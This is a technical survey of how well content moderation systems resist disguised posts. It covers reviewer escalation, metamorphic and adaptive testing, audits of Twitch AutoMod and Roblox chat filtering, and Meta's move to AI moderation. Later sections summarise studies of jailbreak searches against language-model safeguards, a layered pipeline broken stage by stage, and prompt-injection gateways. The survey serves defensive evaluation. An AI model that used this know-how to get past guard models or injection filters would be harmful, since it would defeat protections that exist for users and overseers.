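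The five copies' explanations and votes together predicted human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the votes alone and 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence. The posts came from the hate speech collection on which Yadav's six questions scored 0.52, although the two studies used different samples. Adding the explanations gave no advantage when all five copies had the same instructions.

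This method is less promising for altered input. Copies of one model share a tokenizer and training data, so if none of them recognizes a code word, they will probably all classify the post as acceptable. Because the researchers measured success by whether human raters disagreed, a disguised insult that raters all considered abusive would not count as a post to escalate. Running five copies on every post is also expensive, so a platform would probably reserve them for a later stage of a cascade.

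People can also decide in advance where to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules, and the model's decision counted only for comments that contained one of the keywords. The rules made the model more precise. But when its training data came from a different source than the comments, it still did worse than simple rules that ignored the model.

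Keyword rules do not depend on the score, but they can miss misspelled words. A comment with "folo" would not match the keyword "fool". In the study, comments that matched no rule received no action, so the insult would have stayed up. Sending every unmatched comment to reviewers would catch it, but most comments match no rule, so the queue would be very long.

### Queues and missing labels

A fixed pair of thresholds does not adjust to reviewers' workload. If reviewers can handle 140,000 posts a day, the 138,000 in the earlier example cause no delay. With 153,900 posts a day, the queue grows by 13,900 daily, and after ten days a new post waits about a day for review. Meanwhile, a harmful post may stay visible or a harmless one hidden. The platform's software also has to wait for the reviewer's decision before imposing a penalty. Discord's software did not do this when it suspended users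 over pictures of grids.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that responds to the queue. The system groups posts into types based on their features and escalates a post if

*w* × *r* × *t* > *Q*,

where *r* is the expected loss per hour from deciding without a reviewer, *t* the number of hours for which people are likely to view the post, *Q* the number of similar posts already waiting and *w* a weight that balances the two sides. A short queue lets through posts with little at stake, while a long one admits only those for which a mistake would be expensive.

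The expected loss also depends on how much posts of the same type differ from one another, which fixed thresholds on an average score don't take into account. Posts containing the word "duck" may be harmless on average, so their average score could fall well below the lower threshold. But if a few use the word as an insult, a reviewer can separate those from the posts about birds. Reviewing a type with a borderline average achieves less if its posts are nearly alike, because one decision suits them all.

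Lykouris and Weng prove that the extra loss under their rule grows at most with the square root of a post's maximum lifetime, whereas relying only on software or only on people can make the loss grow in proportion to that lifetime. In their simulations, the rule also performs better than methods that ignore the queue. They assume that reviewers always recognise the true harm of a post.

The choice of which posts to review also affects what the classifier learns. Only reviewed posts receive a human label, and many platforms train the classifier further on those labels. If the system never escalates a certain kind of post, the classifier receives no labels that could correct its mistakes on that kind. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. Their learning algorithm reserves one place in the queue for a post whose type is still uncertain, even when the review is worthwhile only for the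 label it provides.

That reserved place helps with new kinds of post only if the system classifies them as new. If a misspelt insult had features resembling those of neutral remarks, the system would assign it to a type with thousands of harmless examples and would not request another label. Escalating some posts at random avoids this problem because the choice does not depend on the posts' features.

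### How accurately people judge altered posts

Kivlichan and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers are correct with probability *c*, their formula becomes

combined accuracy = model accuracy + *a* × (*e* + *c* − 1).

The earlier example had a 96% accurate model, a review rate of 5% and a review efficiency of 40%. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy would be 97.5%, instead of the 98% with perfect reviewers. If reviewers were right less than 60% of the time, the results would be worse than with the model alone.

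None of these escalation studies measured how accurately professional moderators judge altered content. Tests with human readers by Kurita and colleagues, by Lee and colleagues, and in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* offer indirect evidence, suggesting that people cope well with changes to spelling and appearance, at least in languages they know and when they have time to look.

The Korean speakers in Lee and colleagues' study restored altered sentences but did not have to apply a platform's rules to them, as a reviewer would. Test participants also expect to find something unusual, whereas a reviewer works through thousands of ordinary posts. Code words are probably harder to recognise than altered spellings, because a reviewer who has never met a term has no familiar spelling to recover. A reviewer who reads only English may also be unable to judge a Tamil-English post.

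Reviewers' mistakes can also spread to the classifier. If a reviewer clears a post because its code word is unfamiliar, the classifier may later learn from that decision that the word is harmless. A platform can measure these mistakes by adding altered posts with known labels to the ordinary queue and comparing reviewers' decisions on them with decisions on plain versions of similar posts. Separating the results by language and kind of alteration would show which posts need a specialist, the surrounding conversation or a glossary of current terms.

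### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside firms for content enforcement over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would introduce the new AI systems once they consistently performed better than its existing methods.

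Meta reports that in early tests the systems caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. They also found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. Some of that gain may come from the systems checking cases that reviewers were never sent, rather than from better judgment.

The change matters for altered input because Meta wants AI to take over areas where people constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Meta says the systems can adapt quickly to new code words, slang and emoji meanings, and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. The announcement gives no miss rate for altered posts in any of these languages, so it doesn't show how well the systems handle new disguises.

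Press accounts of Meta's plan to raise the AI share of review from about half to 90% all draw on a Financial Times report, but they differ on how much content the 90% covers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, concludes that AI will soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads, whereas heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder limit the 90% to certain types of content. The percentages refer to work that would otherwise go to people, not all posts, most of which software already handled. Even so, for content that moves from 50% to 90%, people would make a fifth as many decisions as before.

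According to heise, Meta trained the language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and some staff think the company lacks adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. Appeals provide useful labels for wrongful removals but contain few examples of disguised violations that the system allowed, so the models would have to learn about those from other data.

Meta still has people decide some cases, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. These cases normally reach a person only after a system or another user has flagged a possible problem, so they would rarely include a disguised post that scored 0.01.

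## Testing the whole pipeline for robustness

Only a test of the complete system can find disguised violations that get past both the software and the reviewers. In the cascade example, an altered post got through even though neither model had changed its classification. Testers therefore have to submit whole posts where users do and record what finally happens to them.

### A test procedure

The test starts with seeds, which are unaltered items with known labels. The violating seeds should come partly from random samples and user reports, because items the system has already caught leave out everything it misses. The acceptable seeds should include hard cases, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to object to it. None of the seeds should appear in the training data.

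The team then alters every seed in several ways, one class of alteration at a time, so it can trace a failure to its cause. The acceptable seeds need the same alterations as the violating ones. If only the violations had odd spelling, a system that flagged all odd spelling would get a perfect score.

People have to check whether each altered item still has its original meaning. They should see it without the seed, because someone who has just read "What a fool" will recognise "What a folo" more easily than a user who sees only the altered version. If they cannot recover the meaning, the item does not belong in the test. If the alteration has changed the meaning, as when two new words made the false headline in Meta's example true, the item needs a new label.

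Next, the team runs both versions of each item through the same compression, cleaning, models and thresholds as live posts, using test accounts whose posts nobody else can see. It logs the cleaned text or transcript, every score and the final outcome. If the two versions end differently, the team can use the log to find where they diverged, which an outside auditor couldn't do from the outcome alone. The team sends escalated items to the ordinary review queue without marking them as tests. The test should continue to the penalty, because Discord's wrongful suspensions came from faults after the matching step, which a test of the hash alone would have missed.

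For each class of alteration, the team reports the miss rate, the false-flag rate, the review rate and

changed-decision rate = pairs with different outcomes / all pairs,

where a pair is a seed and its altered version. A low changed-decision rate means little by itself. One classifier in the Tamil-English study never changed a decision because it sent everything to review.

All of these figures depend on the thresholds, so the team should test with the ones it plans to run live. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) studied related detectors, which look for text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The best detector changed with the test setting, and a detector that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones on average did not always perform well when few false flags were allowed.

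The review rate also needs adjusting, because a test contains far more violations than ordinary traffic. The team can estimate the review rate on the platform by calculating separate rates for violating and acceptable items, then weighting them by how common each type is there.

### Metamorphic testing

Comparing the decisions on a seed and its altered version is a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is hard to establish for every input. The tester specifies how two outputs should be related instead of what each should be. Here, "What a fool" and "What a folo" should get the same decision. One label on the seed covers all its altered versions, so a program can generate thousands of test cases without further labeling.

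*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to text moderation, and OASIS and MTAM later did the same for images and audio. For MTTM, the researchers first sampled 2,000 real messages from collections of tweets, British text-message spam, reviews on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and abusive Chinese posts. Three annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and found that people had deliberately altered 121 of those. From these 121 messages, the researchers derived eleven rules: six for characters, four for words and one for adding harmless text. Some rules have little evidence behind them. One of the character rules came from a single message, while sound-alike words appeared in 36.4% of the altered messages.

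A program then applied the rules to abuse, spam and sexual text in English and Chinese. Two annotators checked 1,100 of the results, judging the toxicity of one sentence at a time in shuffled order. They gave the altered sentences an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. Such checks are necessary because earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that 44% of the cases from leading test generators changed the meaning or had faulty grammar.

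The highest error-finding rates were 83.9% for Google's system, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's, although Baidu's detailed results include a rate of 52.2%. These are maximums across all rules and kinds of content, and the results for individual rules are more useful. The table shows some of the individual results for abusive text, along with results for an academic BERT model.

| Alteration | Google (%) | Baidu (%) | Huawei (%) | Academic model (%) |
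|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted in words | 57.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary letters inserted in words | 72.7 | 12.1 | 56.2 | 88.9 |
| Spaces inserted in words | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| Sound-alike words | 73.4 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| Harmless text added | 41.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Baidu and Huawei almost certainly removed symbols and spaces before classification. Wang and colleagues also suggest this and cite a Baidu patent that describes such cleaning. Huawei's rate rises from 2.2% to 56.2% when the inserted characters are ordinary letters, which a cleaning rule cannot safely delete. Someone who tested Huawei's classifier without its preprocessing would have reported that it was weak against symbols, a problem users never encounter. The columns cannot be used to rank the companies, because the two Chinese systems and Google's received different messages.

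These systems are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same companies' products perform now. The method is still useful because it needs only one query per test case. In the same study, two methods that search for a successful alteration took 72 and 605 times as long. Metamorphic testing is therefore fast enough for a team to repeat on every release.

### What the error-finding rate leaves out

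As with MTAM, the error-finding rate leaves out violations that a system missed before anyone altered them. If those messages also get through when altered, then

miss rate on altered items = 1 − *c* × (1 − *e*),

where *c* is the share of unaltered violations the system catches and *e* the error-finding rate.

Huawei's system caught only 598 of the 1,515 original abusive messages, or 39.5%. When the researchers added harmless text to abusive messages, its error-finding rate was 0%, the best possible score, but it would still miss about 60% of the altered messages because it had missed that share of the originals.

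Even this corrected miss rate would not apply to real traffic. MTTM altered every test message, while people had deliberately altered only about 8% of the toxic messages in the initial sample. The program also altered every word on its list of telltale words, and the systems made fewer errors when it altered only half of them. To estimate the miss rate on real traffic, a team needs to know how often each alteration occurs on its platform and how heavily people apply it.

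Wang and colleagues also used the test to improve a classifier. They trained a BERT model to detect abuse, collected 300 altered messages that fooled it, and retrained it with these added to its training data. The test's error-finding rates fell from a range of 12.0% to 81.4% to a range of 0% to 5.9%, while the model's accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

The same rules produced both the training and the test messages, so the result, like the one for KOTOX, is weak evidence of performance on new alterations. A fairer test would leave several rules out of training and report the results for messages altered by those rules separately.

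The new training messages were also all toxic, so the model may have learned to flag messages for odd spelling alone. Measuring its accuracy on conventionally spelt text would not have shown this.

### Hand-written tests

A metamorphic test also cannot detect a mistake that the system makes consistently. If a classifier flags "I hate pizza" both with and without a spelling error, it passes the test because its decision stays the same.

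Functional tests catch this kind of mistake because a person specifies the right answer for each case. In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 29 such tests for hate speech classifiers, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. They argued that measuring accuracy on held-out data, which developers keep out of training, makes it difficult to find a model's specific weaknesses. Held-out data can also share the gaps and biases of the training data. Each functional test checks one ability, using cases that share the same correct label. In an example from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), a model should flag "I hate women" but allow "I hate pizza".

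*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 36,582 cases written by native-speaking experts. It drops reclaimed slurs from the English tests, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and adapts the spelling tests to the Arabic and Chinese scripts. It has 27 tests for most languages and 25 for Mandarin. Some cover acceptable posts that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to oppose it. A classifier that relies on individual words will tend to flag these posts.

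Writing the cases takes expert time, so a hand-written collection can include only a few spellings of each sentence. A team can get the benefits of both methods by using hand-written cases as the seeds of a metamorphic test. The altered version of "I hate pizza" then has a known label, so the test can count a false flag even when the system makes the same decision about both versions. The team still has to add threads, images and recordings, because these collections contain only single pieces of text.

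Public tests also become less useful over time. Once developers can train on the test cases, or adjust thresholds until their system passes them, a high score may not predict how well the system handles new posts.

### Testers who respond to the system

A fixed test gives each item one chance to get through. A user whose post is blocked can try again, and an adaptive tester does the same, changing each attempt in response to what the system has blocked. If each attempt has a chance *m* of getting through, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

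P(at least one gets through) = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 14% for three attempts and 46% for twelve. The formula does not include learning, which can make later attempts more successful than earlier ones. It can also overstate the benefit of extra attempts, because a system that reliably recognises a particular message may block every version of it.

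Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, found that seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of harmful Chinese texts in a fixed test and 80.3% after twelve rounds of adaptive testing.

The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill and on how many attempts the system allows, so the report should describe both. A test with unlimited attempts can underestimate the robustness of a platform that suspends accounts after a few removals, unless people there can easily open new ones. The tester should get the same feedback as a user, and a second test should cover someone with many accounts. People have to confirm that each item that gets through has kept its meaning, because a tester can get any message through by removing whatever made it a violation.

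Adaptive testing works best when it alternates with repairs. After each round, the builders train the system on some of the items it misclassified and keep the rest for testing, then the testers start again on the new version. Items from earlier rounds stay in the test to show whether the system has become worse at handling them.

*RADAR* (2026) automates this process for fake news written by language models. One model rewrites news with factual changes, and a detector compares the result with other retrieved documents. The system turns the detector's decisions into written criticism that identifies suspicious passages, and the first model uses this criticism in its next rewrite. The detector then trains on the new examples. It generally improved from round to round.

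This kind of improvement can be narrower than it looks. A detector that trains repeatedly against one generator may learn patterns specific to that generator, and human testers can run out of ideas. A fall in the testers' success rate is stronger evidence of improvement if people who took no part in the earlier rounds also find the system harder to get past. The builders also need to measure false flags after every round, because they could stop any tester by blocking more posts of every kind.

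### Meta's testing agent

Companies can also use AI to test their own defences. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026), published in October, describes an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in the company's defences (red-teaming) to identify new tactics before they spread. Meta introduced it with other changes to advertising review after people had bought ads that seemed harmless but led to illegal material on other sites. In September, OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026) had recorded more than 300 such paid ads with AI-generated abuse material that Meta's automated review failed to block.

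An ad that looks innocent but links to something illegal would go undetected in any test that submitted only its picture and text. Meta now also examines the pages that ads link to. To test that step, a team has to link its test ads to a harmless page that the test system treats as prohibited.

Meta gives no results for the agent, so there is no public evidence yet of how well it works. The company reports acting on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, more than 97% of which it found before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only content that Meta acted on and leaves out any ad that neither its systems nor its users noticed, so it could stay the same while the miss rate rose.

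The number of weaknesses an agent finds is also hard to interpret. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) says that, for systems that generate content, finding more harmful outputs may only mean that a company has widened its testing. An operator can make the count more informative by reporting successes as a share of attempts for each class of alteration, and by giving the agent the same starting items and number of attempts for every release.

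### When a good average hides a failure

Suppose a team tests a new text moderation system with 200 violating and 800 acceptable seeds. The team submits each seed in its plain form and in five altered forms, for 6,000 items in all. Accuracy here is the share of items without an automated error, so escalated items count as correct.

| Form | Miss rate (%) | False-flag rate (%) | Changed decisions (%) | Review rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
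|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 1.0 | – | 5.0 | 98.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 98.0 |
| Misspellings | 9.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 96.6 |
| Extra spaces | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 97.8 |
| Screenshots of the text | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 96.4 |
| Sound-alike words | 60.0 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 87.2 |
| All forms | 16.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 95.7 |

The system misses 60% of violations that contain sound-alike words, despite an average accuracy of 95.7%. Its accuracy on items with sound-alike words is still 87.2%, because four in five of those items are acceptable. A system that allowed everything would score 80% on them.

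The review rate is lower for sound-alikes than for plain text, which helps to explain the failure. The system is allowing these posts with high confidence instead of sending them for review.

The overall miss rate in live use might barely reflect a system's weakness against sound-alike words. If 4% of violations used them, and the system missed 60% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be 7.2%. The weakness still matters because sound-alikes were the most common alteration in MTTM's sample of real messages, and more people may use them once they notice that they work.

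### What should block a launch

The team should set limits for each class before it sees any results, because bad results are easy to excuse afterwards. Suppose it allows a miss rate of at most 15% and a false-flag rate of at most 3% in every class, and a total review load its staff can handle. The team then can't launch because of the sound-alike result, regardless of the average. Limits should be stricter for severe harms than for mild insults.

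The limits have to allow for chance. With 200 violating seeds, the true miss rate for sound-alikes is probably between 53% and 67%, so they clearly fail. The result for screenshots is less certain, because a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of almost 15%. Even when a test finds no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of violating seeds. For example, a system that misses none of 30 seeds could still have a true miss rate of 10%. Five respellings of the same insult do not count as five seeds, because they are likely to fail together.

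False flags should also be grounds for blocking a launch, especially on posts in dialect or mixed languages. The quickest way to catch more sound-alikes is to lower a threshold, but that could replace missed posts with false flags on people whose writing differs from the training data. After any repair, the team has to rerun the whole test, including the classes that passed.

If the current system misses more sound-alikes than the new one, say 80% of them, blocking the launch leaves users exposed to more abuse. The team could reasonably launch the new system if it is no worse in any other class, provided that the team sends posts with known sound-alikes to reviewers and sets a date for fixing the fault.

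That argument does not apply to a new product, which exposes nobody to harm until it launches. If the product fails its safety tests, the company can keep it unreleased until it passes. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) concerns a failure of this kind.

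## Judging whether layering has closed the gaps

A system can pass its launch test even if one of its layers contributes nothing. Every layer uses computation and can wrongly flag acceptable posts, so a team needs to check whether each one catches altered content that the others miss. Outsiders have the same question when a company announces that a new layer has made its service safer.

### What would count as proof

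The most direct test is to run the same altered violations through the whole system twice, once with the layer and once without it. Items with the same outcome both times cancel out, which leaves

reduction in miss rate = (violations caught only with the layer − violations caught only without it) / all violations tested.

Suppose a team tests 400 altered violations, and the system catches 40 of them only when the layer is on and 12 only when it is off. A layer can lose catches, for example, when a second stage clears posts that the first stage would have flagged. Overall, the miss rate falls by 7 percentage points, and the true reduction is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points.

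The two versions also need the same false-flag rate. In the earlier example of two parallel detectors whose errors overlap, adding the second raised recall from 70% to 78.4% and the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.4%. Lowering the first detector's threshold might have done just as well. To check, the team can lower it until that detector alone also wrongly flags 1.4% of acceptable posts, then compare its recall with the pair's 78.4%.

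A fixed set of items covers only the alterations that the testers already know. An adaptive tester should therefore also try to get past both versions, with the same number of attempts at each. A layer that performs well on the fixed set but poorly against the adaptive tester may be catching only known alterations.

The last requirement is a test on live traffic, because no test set reproduces how often people use each alteration. A platform can randomly assign users to moderation with or without the layer. It should assign whole accounts rather than single posts, since people who have a post blocked may try again. Reviewers then judge a random sample of posts from each group, including posts that every layer allowed. If leaving some users without the layer would be unsafe, the platform can first run it silently and record what it would have done, but this does not show how users would react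 to its actions.

### What "without the layer" means

The result of testing a layer by switching it off depends on where the posts it would have judged go instead. Suppose a second stage receives 1,000 uncertain posts, of which 600 break the rules, and flags 570 of those. If all 1,000 posts are allowed when the stage is off, the stage appears to add 570 catches. If they go to human reviewers who would catch 580, the stage slightly raises the miss rate, although it may save a great deal of work.

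Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this effect in Barbican, a gateway from their own research group that checks text passing between a language model and outside tools for hidden instructions. Its early stages settle most inputs, and a neural classifier judges the uncertain ones. They ran 25,000 prompts through it, half of them attacks, and switched the classifier off in three ways.

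| What happened to the inputs the classifier would have judged | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The system allowed them, unless a later check blocked them | 674 |
| They stayed unresolved, and the system blocked nearly all of them by default | 135 |
| The system treated them as malicious, its normal fallback | 12 |

The researchers then overrode the classifier's answers, making them all "malicious" in one run and all "harmless" in the next. The two runs differed on only 152 inputs, so no classifier in that position could have affected more than 152 decisions. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have done better than one that always answered "malicious". This is why replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made little difference.

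A moderation team can run the same check by making a layer answer "allow" for every post, then "flag" for every post, and comparing the outcomes. If few outcomes differ, a better model in that layer will help little, and the team should instead change which posts reach the layer or how its answer affects the final decision.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined 19 published designs for layered defences against hidden instructions. Sixteen measured a layer's contribution by removing or isolating parts, but only one fully stated what happened to the removed part's inputs. Their own numbers come from a single system and mostly from prompts its developers generated, so their method is more likely than their numbers to apply to other systems.

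### Seven safeguards around one language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards meant to stop a language model from giving harmful answers. One was a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. Two were probes that look for signs of harm in the main model's internal activity. The others were two filters for unusual text, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a step that answers several slightly changed copies of a request and goes with the majority.

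The main model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. An automated search acted as the adaptive tester and looked for wordings that would get harmful answers to 100 requests. The researchers ran it three times against each safeguard and measured three quantities that people often confuse:

- Shared vulnerability is the tendency of the same requests to get past two safeguards when the tester can choose a different wording for each.
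- Correlated failure is the tendency of two safeguards to miss the same wording, and is what the joint-miss formula uses.
- Whole-stack failure is how often a tester who adapts to all the layers together gets past them.

Suppose one respelling of "What a fool" gets past detector A and a different one gets past detector B. Both detectors are vulnerable to the same insult, but each might catch the spelling that the other misses. Running them together could then stop both spellings, though the tester might still find a third that gets past both.

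Two safeguards can fail on the same requests because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard. To measure this baseline overlap, the researchers ran the search repeatedly with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between two runs was 0.620, and individual comparisons ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the highest correlation was 0.646, which is within that range. Pairs with the guard model had far lower correlations because it blocked almost everything and left few successes to compare. The study therefore provides no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond the requests that were easy anyway.

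To measure correlated failure, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 wordings. Two safeguards had a perfect correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of them. Two others blocked 7 and 30. Each of these four had a threshold set to block about 1% of ordinary requests, and at that setting they gave almost no protection against an adaptive tester. A team that compared the detectors only with each other could have mistaken these results for a shared blind spot, so the comparison should always include a version with no detector.

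The researchers measured how often requests got past the whole stack and compared that rate with a prediction, the share of requests that had got past every safeguard when each was tested separately.

| Safeguards | Predicted success (%) | Measured success (%) | Success against the best one alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
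| Both filters for unusual text | 65.3 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Both internal probes | 67.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 |
| One probe and the refusal instruction | 67.0 | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| One text filter and the majority vote | 59.0 | 65.7 | 64.7 |

None of the four pairs of layers stopped more attempts than the better layer in the pair did alone. Six layers together improved on the best single layer by about 7 percentage points, less than the 17 points predicted from the separate tests.

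The guard model accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The search succeeded on 74% of attempts with no safeguard and on 3% with the guard model alone. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the rate to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A second search method got past the guard model on 19% of attempts, though it tried only a thirtieth as many wordings as the first. With no safeguard, it succeeded on only 22%, so the guard model barely hindered it. The comparison may understate the guard model's effect, because the researchers gave searches against a safeguard a head start. Still, a team that tested with only the first method would have thought its best layer was nearly impossible to get past.

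The full stack was also far too strict. The researchers gave it 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested individually, 60 of these requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no individual safeguard had refused. The guard model alone refused 26, and the main model with no safeguards refused 8. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model more than tripled wrongful refusals, with almost no measurable gain in protection.

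### What carries over to platform moderation

The study's percentages do not apply directly to platforms. The study used small, old models and 100 requests, and an automatic grader judged the answers. One of the researchers checked 618 answers and considered more of them harmful than the grader did. The harmless requests were also hard cases, whereas most posts on a platform look nothing like a violation.

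The jump from 60% to 83% occurred because two of the safeguards changed the request or the instructions that accompanied it, so the main model and the remaining safeguards worked with different text than in the separate tests. Some platforms can avoid this problem, because detectors that only score a post do not change what the others see. If every detector sees the same version and any one can flag it, the system wrongly flags exactly the posts that at least one detector wrongly flags. Predictions from separate tests can fail when an earlier layer changes what later ones receive, as cleaning, transcription and translation do. A team that adds such a step has to measure false flags on the assembled system.

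Difficulty matters on platforms as well. Suppose half of all altered violations are easy and two detectors each miss 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each detector misses 90%. Within each half, the detectors' misses are independent. Overall, each detector misses 50%, and both miss

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41%.

This gives a correlation of 0.64, although the detectors share no mechanism. The 41% is still the right figure for predicting what gets through. But replacing one detector with an equally accurate one of a different design would not lower that figure, because the new detector would find the same posts hard to classify. Calculating the correlation separately for each class of alteration helps show whether the detectors share a fault or the posts are simply difficult.

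When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-2, an open model that refuses harmful requests more readily, the search rarely succeeded and they could no longer measure shared vulnerability reliably. Platforms have the same difficulty when violations are rare or a detector misses very few of them, so they need much larger samples. The six-layer stack still let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%, and did no better than its best layer alone.

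McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, defeating a layered pipeline stage by stage. They note that they built the pipeline themselves, probably from much smaller models than companies use, that they tested only English requests about weapons, and that their highest success rate depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. But they also let the pipeline wrongly block 15% of harmless requests, more than a real service could tolerate, which made the defence look stronger. A platform can at least hide which layer blocked a request by giving the same notice after the same delay every time.

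### Twitch's chat filter

Twitch, a live-streaming service, lets streamers filter their chat with a tool called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it between December 2024 and January 2025. They set AutoMod's discrimination filters to their strictest level and sent more than 107,000 messages from four labelled datasets through the live system, using streams that nobody else could see.

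| Collection | Miss rate (%) | False-flag rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 81 | 9 |
| Messages written to fool classifiers | 59 | 41 |
| Machine-written statements, mostly implied hate | 93 | 2 |
| Implied hate from Twitter | 94 | 3 |
| All four | 78 | 16 |

The two highest miss rates are for indirect hostility. To find out what AutoMod was missing, the auditors replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had allowed. AutoMod then blocked all of them, so it was the slurs that caused the messages to be blocked.

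Relying on particular words also causes false flags. The auditors picked 20 sensitive terms that were not slurs and had a language model write educational or supportive sentences with them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses. Every sentence contained a term likely to trigger the filter, so these figures are poor estimates of how often AutoMod wrongly blocks ordinary chat.

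Altered spelling showed the same reliance. AutoMod blocked all 50 sensitive terms in their plain form, but only 0% to 42% of them when they were altered, depending on which of six alterations was used. It recognised nearly every altered version of a few very common slurs, perhaps because Twitch had prepared for those words specifically.

The audit also comes close to comparing moderation with and without a layer. Twitch appears to have a service-wide filter that removes some messages before AutoMod receives them. On the Twitter collection of implied hate, that filter alone caught 0.18% of the hateful messages. Turning on AutoMod at its lowest setting raised the share to 5.31%, and the strictest setting raised it only to 6.42%. Shukla and colleagues did not report the false-flag rate at each setting, so part of the gain may come from blocking more messages of every kind.

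A third filter, which individual viewers can turn on, added nothing in a small test. The auditors gave it 100 messages that AutoMod had blocked and 100 that it had allowed, and the filter acted on none of the allowed ones. Some of those were probably harmless, but the auditors still concluded that the filter behaves like AutoMod at its strictest setting, which would mean it cannot catch what AutoMod misses.

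A different kind of layer, such as a language model, might help more. The auditors gave seven open language models Twitch's written guidelines and a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod. Judging by their published scores, the models wrongly flagged roughly 19% to 37% of the harmless messages, and AutoMod about 17%. At least two of the models therefore caught about three times as many hateful messages as AutoMod with only slightly more false flags. The auditors did not combine the models with AutoMod or run them in a live chat, where a large model may be too slow.

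All the messages were in English, and nearly all the tests used isolated messages. When the auditors mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 as before, so it seems to have processed each message separately. Twitch may also have changed the system since January 2025.

### Roblox before and after its new layer

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside study of a live chat filter. Roblox, a gaming platform, uses a cascade that sends uncertain messages to very large models. The researchers recorded the public chat window in four popular games, each with settings for ages 9+ and 13+. Software converted 336 hours of video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of about 4% of the messages with hash signs.

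A language model then searched blocks of 50 messages for violations that had stayed visible. The researchers read 440 of the blocks it flagged and confirmed violations in 322, including grooming, harassment and requests for personal information. Many of these violations emerged over several messages, none of which would have looked serious alone.

The study does not give a miss rate for Roblox's filter because the recordings were made after filtering. The researchers could not read most of what the filter had masked or work out how many violations it had stopped. They describe their findings as a lower bound because the language model found only 71% of the unsafe blocks in a test against hand labels. But only 31% of the blocks it flagged in that test were unsafe, and these false positives would inflate an estimate based on its flags. The violations that the researchers confirmed by reading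 are firm evidence that the filter has gaps, but they don't show how common those gaps are.

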